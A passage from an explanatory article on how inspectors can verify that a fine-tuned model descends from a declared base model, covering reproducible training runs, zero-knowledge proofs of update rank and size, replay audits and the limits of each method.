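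*SciCheck* (2026) reduces the storage required. The developer commits to the checkpoints at the end of each pass through the data, and random numbers generated afterwards determine which segments the inspector checks. The developer keeps those segments and deletes the rest. This is a drawback when looking for a hidden intermediate, because the inspector can't go back and examine a suspicious jump in a deleted segment.

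In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) made the entire pretraining run of a 1.6-billion-parameter model reproducible. They released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an Nvidia or Apple graphics processor or an ordinary CPU and get the same bits. Replaying the whole run on one machine isn't feasible, so they want many volunteers to check different steps, and the assurance depends on how many steps those volunteers check.

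Exact arithmetic made the training about five times slower than an optimised ordinary run on the same six machines. Partly for that reason, Donaghy and colleagues trained their model on about a tenth as much text as was used for the comparable OLMo 2 model, and their model performs worse on benchmarks. But if B were trained this way, an inspector could check how it was made, which no comparison between B and S can do.

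### Checking a model without seeing its weights

Developers may refuse to hand over weights and data. Choi and colleagues suggest inspecting them on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust and disclosing only hashes outside it. The inspector could run any of the weight-based tests there.

Cryptography may eventually make the trusted cluster unnecessary. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) describes a scheme in which the developer publishes a commitment to S, a value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. The developer then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that S differs from B only within declared limits and reveals nothing else. The paper points out that a hash alone can't distinguish a small, structured update from an arbitrary one.

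Their most useful proof here shows that the rank of the update is within a limit. LoRA with rank 8 changes a weight matrix by the sum of at most eight matrices, each a column multiplied by a row. Two separate rank-8 stages normally produce a change of rank 16, and ordinary fine-tuning a much higher one. If the developer declares a single rank-8 stage starting from B, a hidden stage would usually push the rank above 8 even if it barely affected the distance, unless it trained the same adapter. An inspector who has the weights can calculate the rank directly, after allowing for rounding.

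Shang and colleagues tested the method on a LoRA fine-tune of GPT-2. Creating the proofs took about six minutes, and checking them took 10.5 milliseconds. The attention matrices passed with a rank limit of 8 and failed with a limit of 4. The cryptography was partly simulated, so the timings are provisional.

Their proof that an update is small looks less reliable. It gives each weight change a random plus or minus sign, adds them up, and repeats this 40 times. Every total must fall below a cutoff, which their formula sets at about 4.4 times the largest permitted norm. An update with 1.5 times the permitted norm should therefore be rejected only about 13% of the time, yet they report rejecting 99.6%. The security argument also uses an upper bound on the chance of a large total as if it were a lower bound. They estimate that a general-purpose proof would take about 11 hours for one 4,096-by-4,096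 matrix, and an 8-billion-parameter model has more than 200 matrices, many of them larger.

Even a sound proof about the size or rank of the update covers only the difference between B and S. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) aims to prove the training itself, from the hash of a public starting model through a declared programme and dataset to the final weights. Such a proof would rule out P. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves only properties of a finished checkpoint, such as its loss on chosen text. This takes less computation but does not show which model the checkpoint descends from.

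B's developer can help too, by sharing the order of B's training data, which lets an inspector test whether S descends from B using only S's outputs. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* also describes a version that works on a few hundred tokens of text, but it requires retraining copies of B through the last part of its training with the data reshuffled. Like the weight tests, this approach can't tell whether B is S's parent or grandparent.

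### When cooperation is enough

With full cooperation, an inspector can confirm the immediate parent of a short fine-tune by replaying it. The inspector checks that the hash of the starting file matches B, then replays every recorded step. If the result matches S bit for bit, the declared base, data and code are enough to produce S, and P's weights could not have entered at any step. At the speed Xia and colleagues measured for a 14-billion-parameter model, replaying 300 steps takes about 27 minutes.

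For longer runs, the inspector has to check a sample of the training intervals, and a passed audit covers only those intervals. A hash of an intermediate checkpoint doesn't show how that checkpoint was produced, so the chain of checkpoints has to go back to B. The inspector also needs suitable hardware and access to the data. Reinforcement learning is harder to audit because every answer the model generated during training has to be recorded or reproduced.

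The larger obstacle is that developers have to plan for exact replay. They can't recover the data order, random seeds or optimiser state from the finished weights if they didn't save them. For most existing models, the inspector will have to settle for confirming ancestry, searching for closer relatives and perhaps doing a trial run.

Even a perfect replay of the training can't show where the training text came from. If the developer used P to write the examples and then trained B on them, S would descend from B and have a complete and accurate training record, even though much of its behaviour came from P. Detecting this would require investigating the data.
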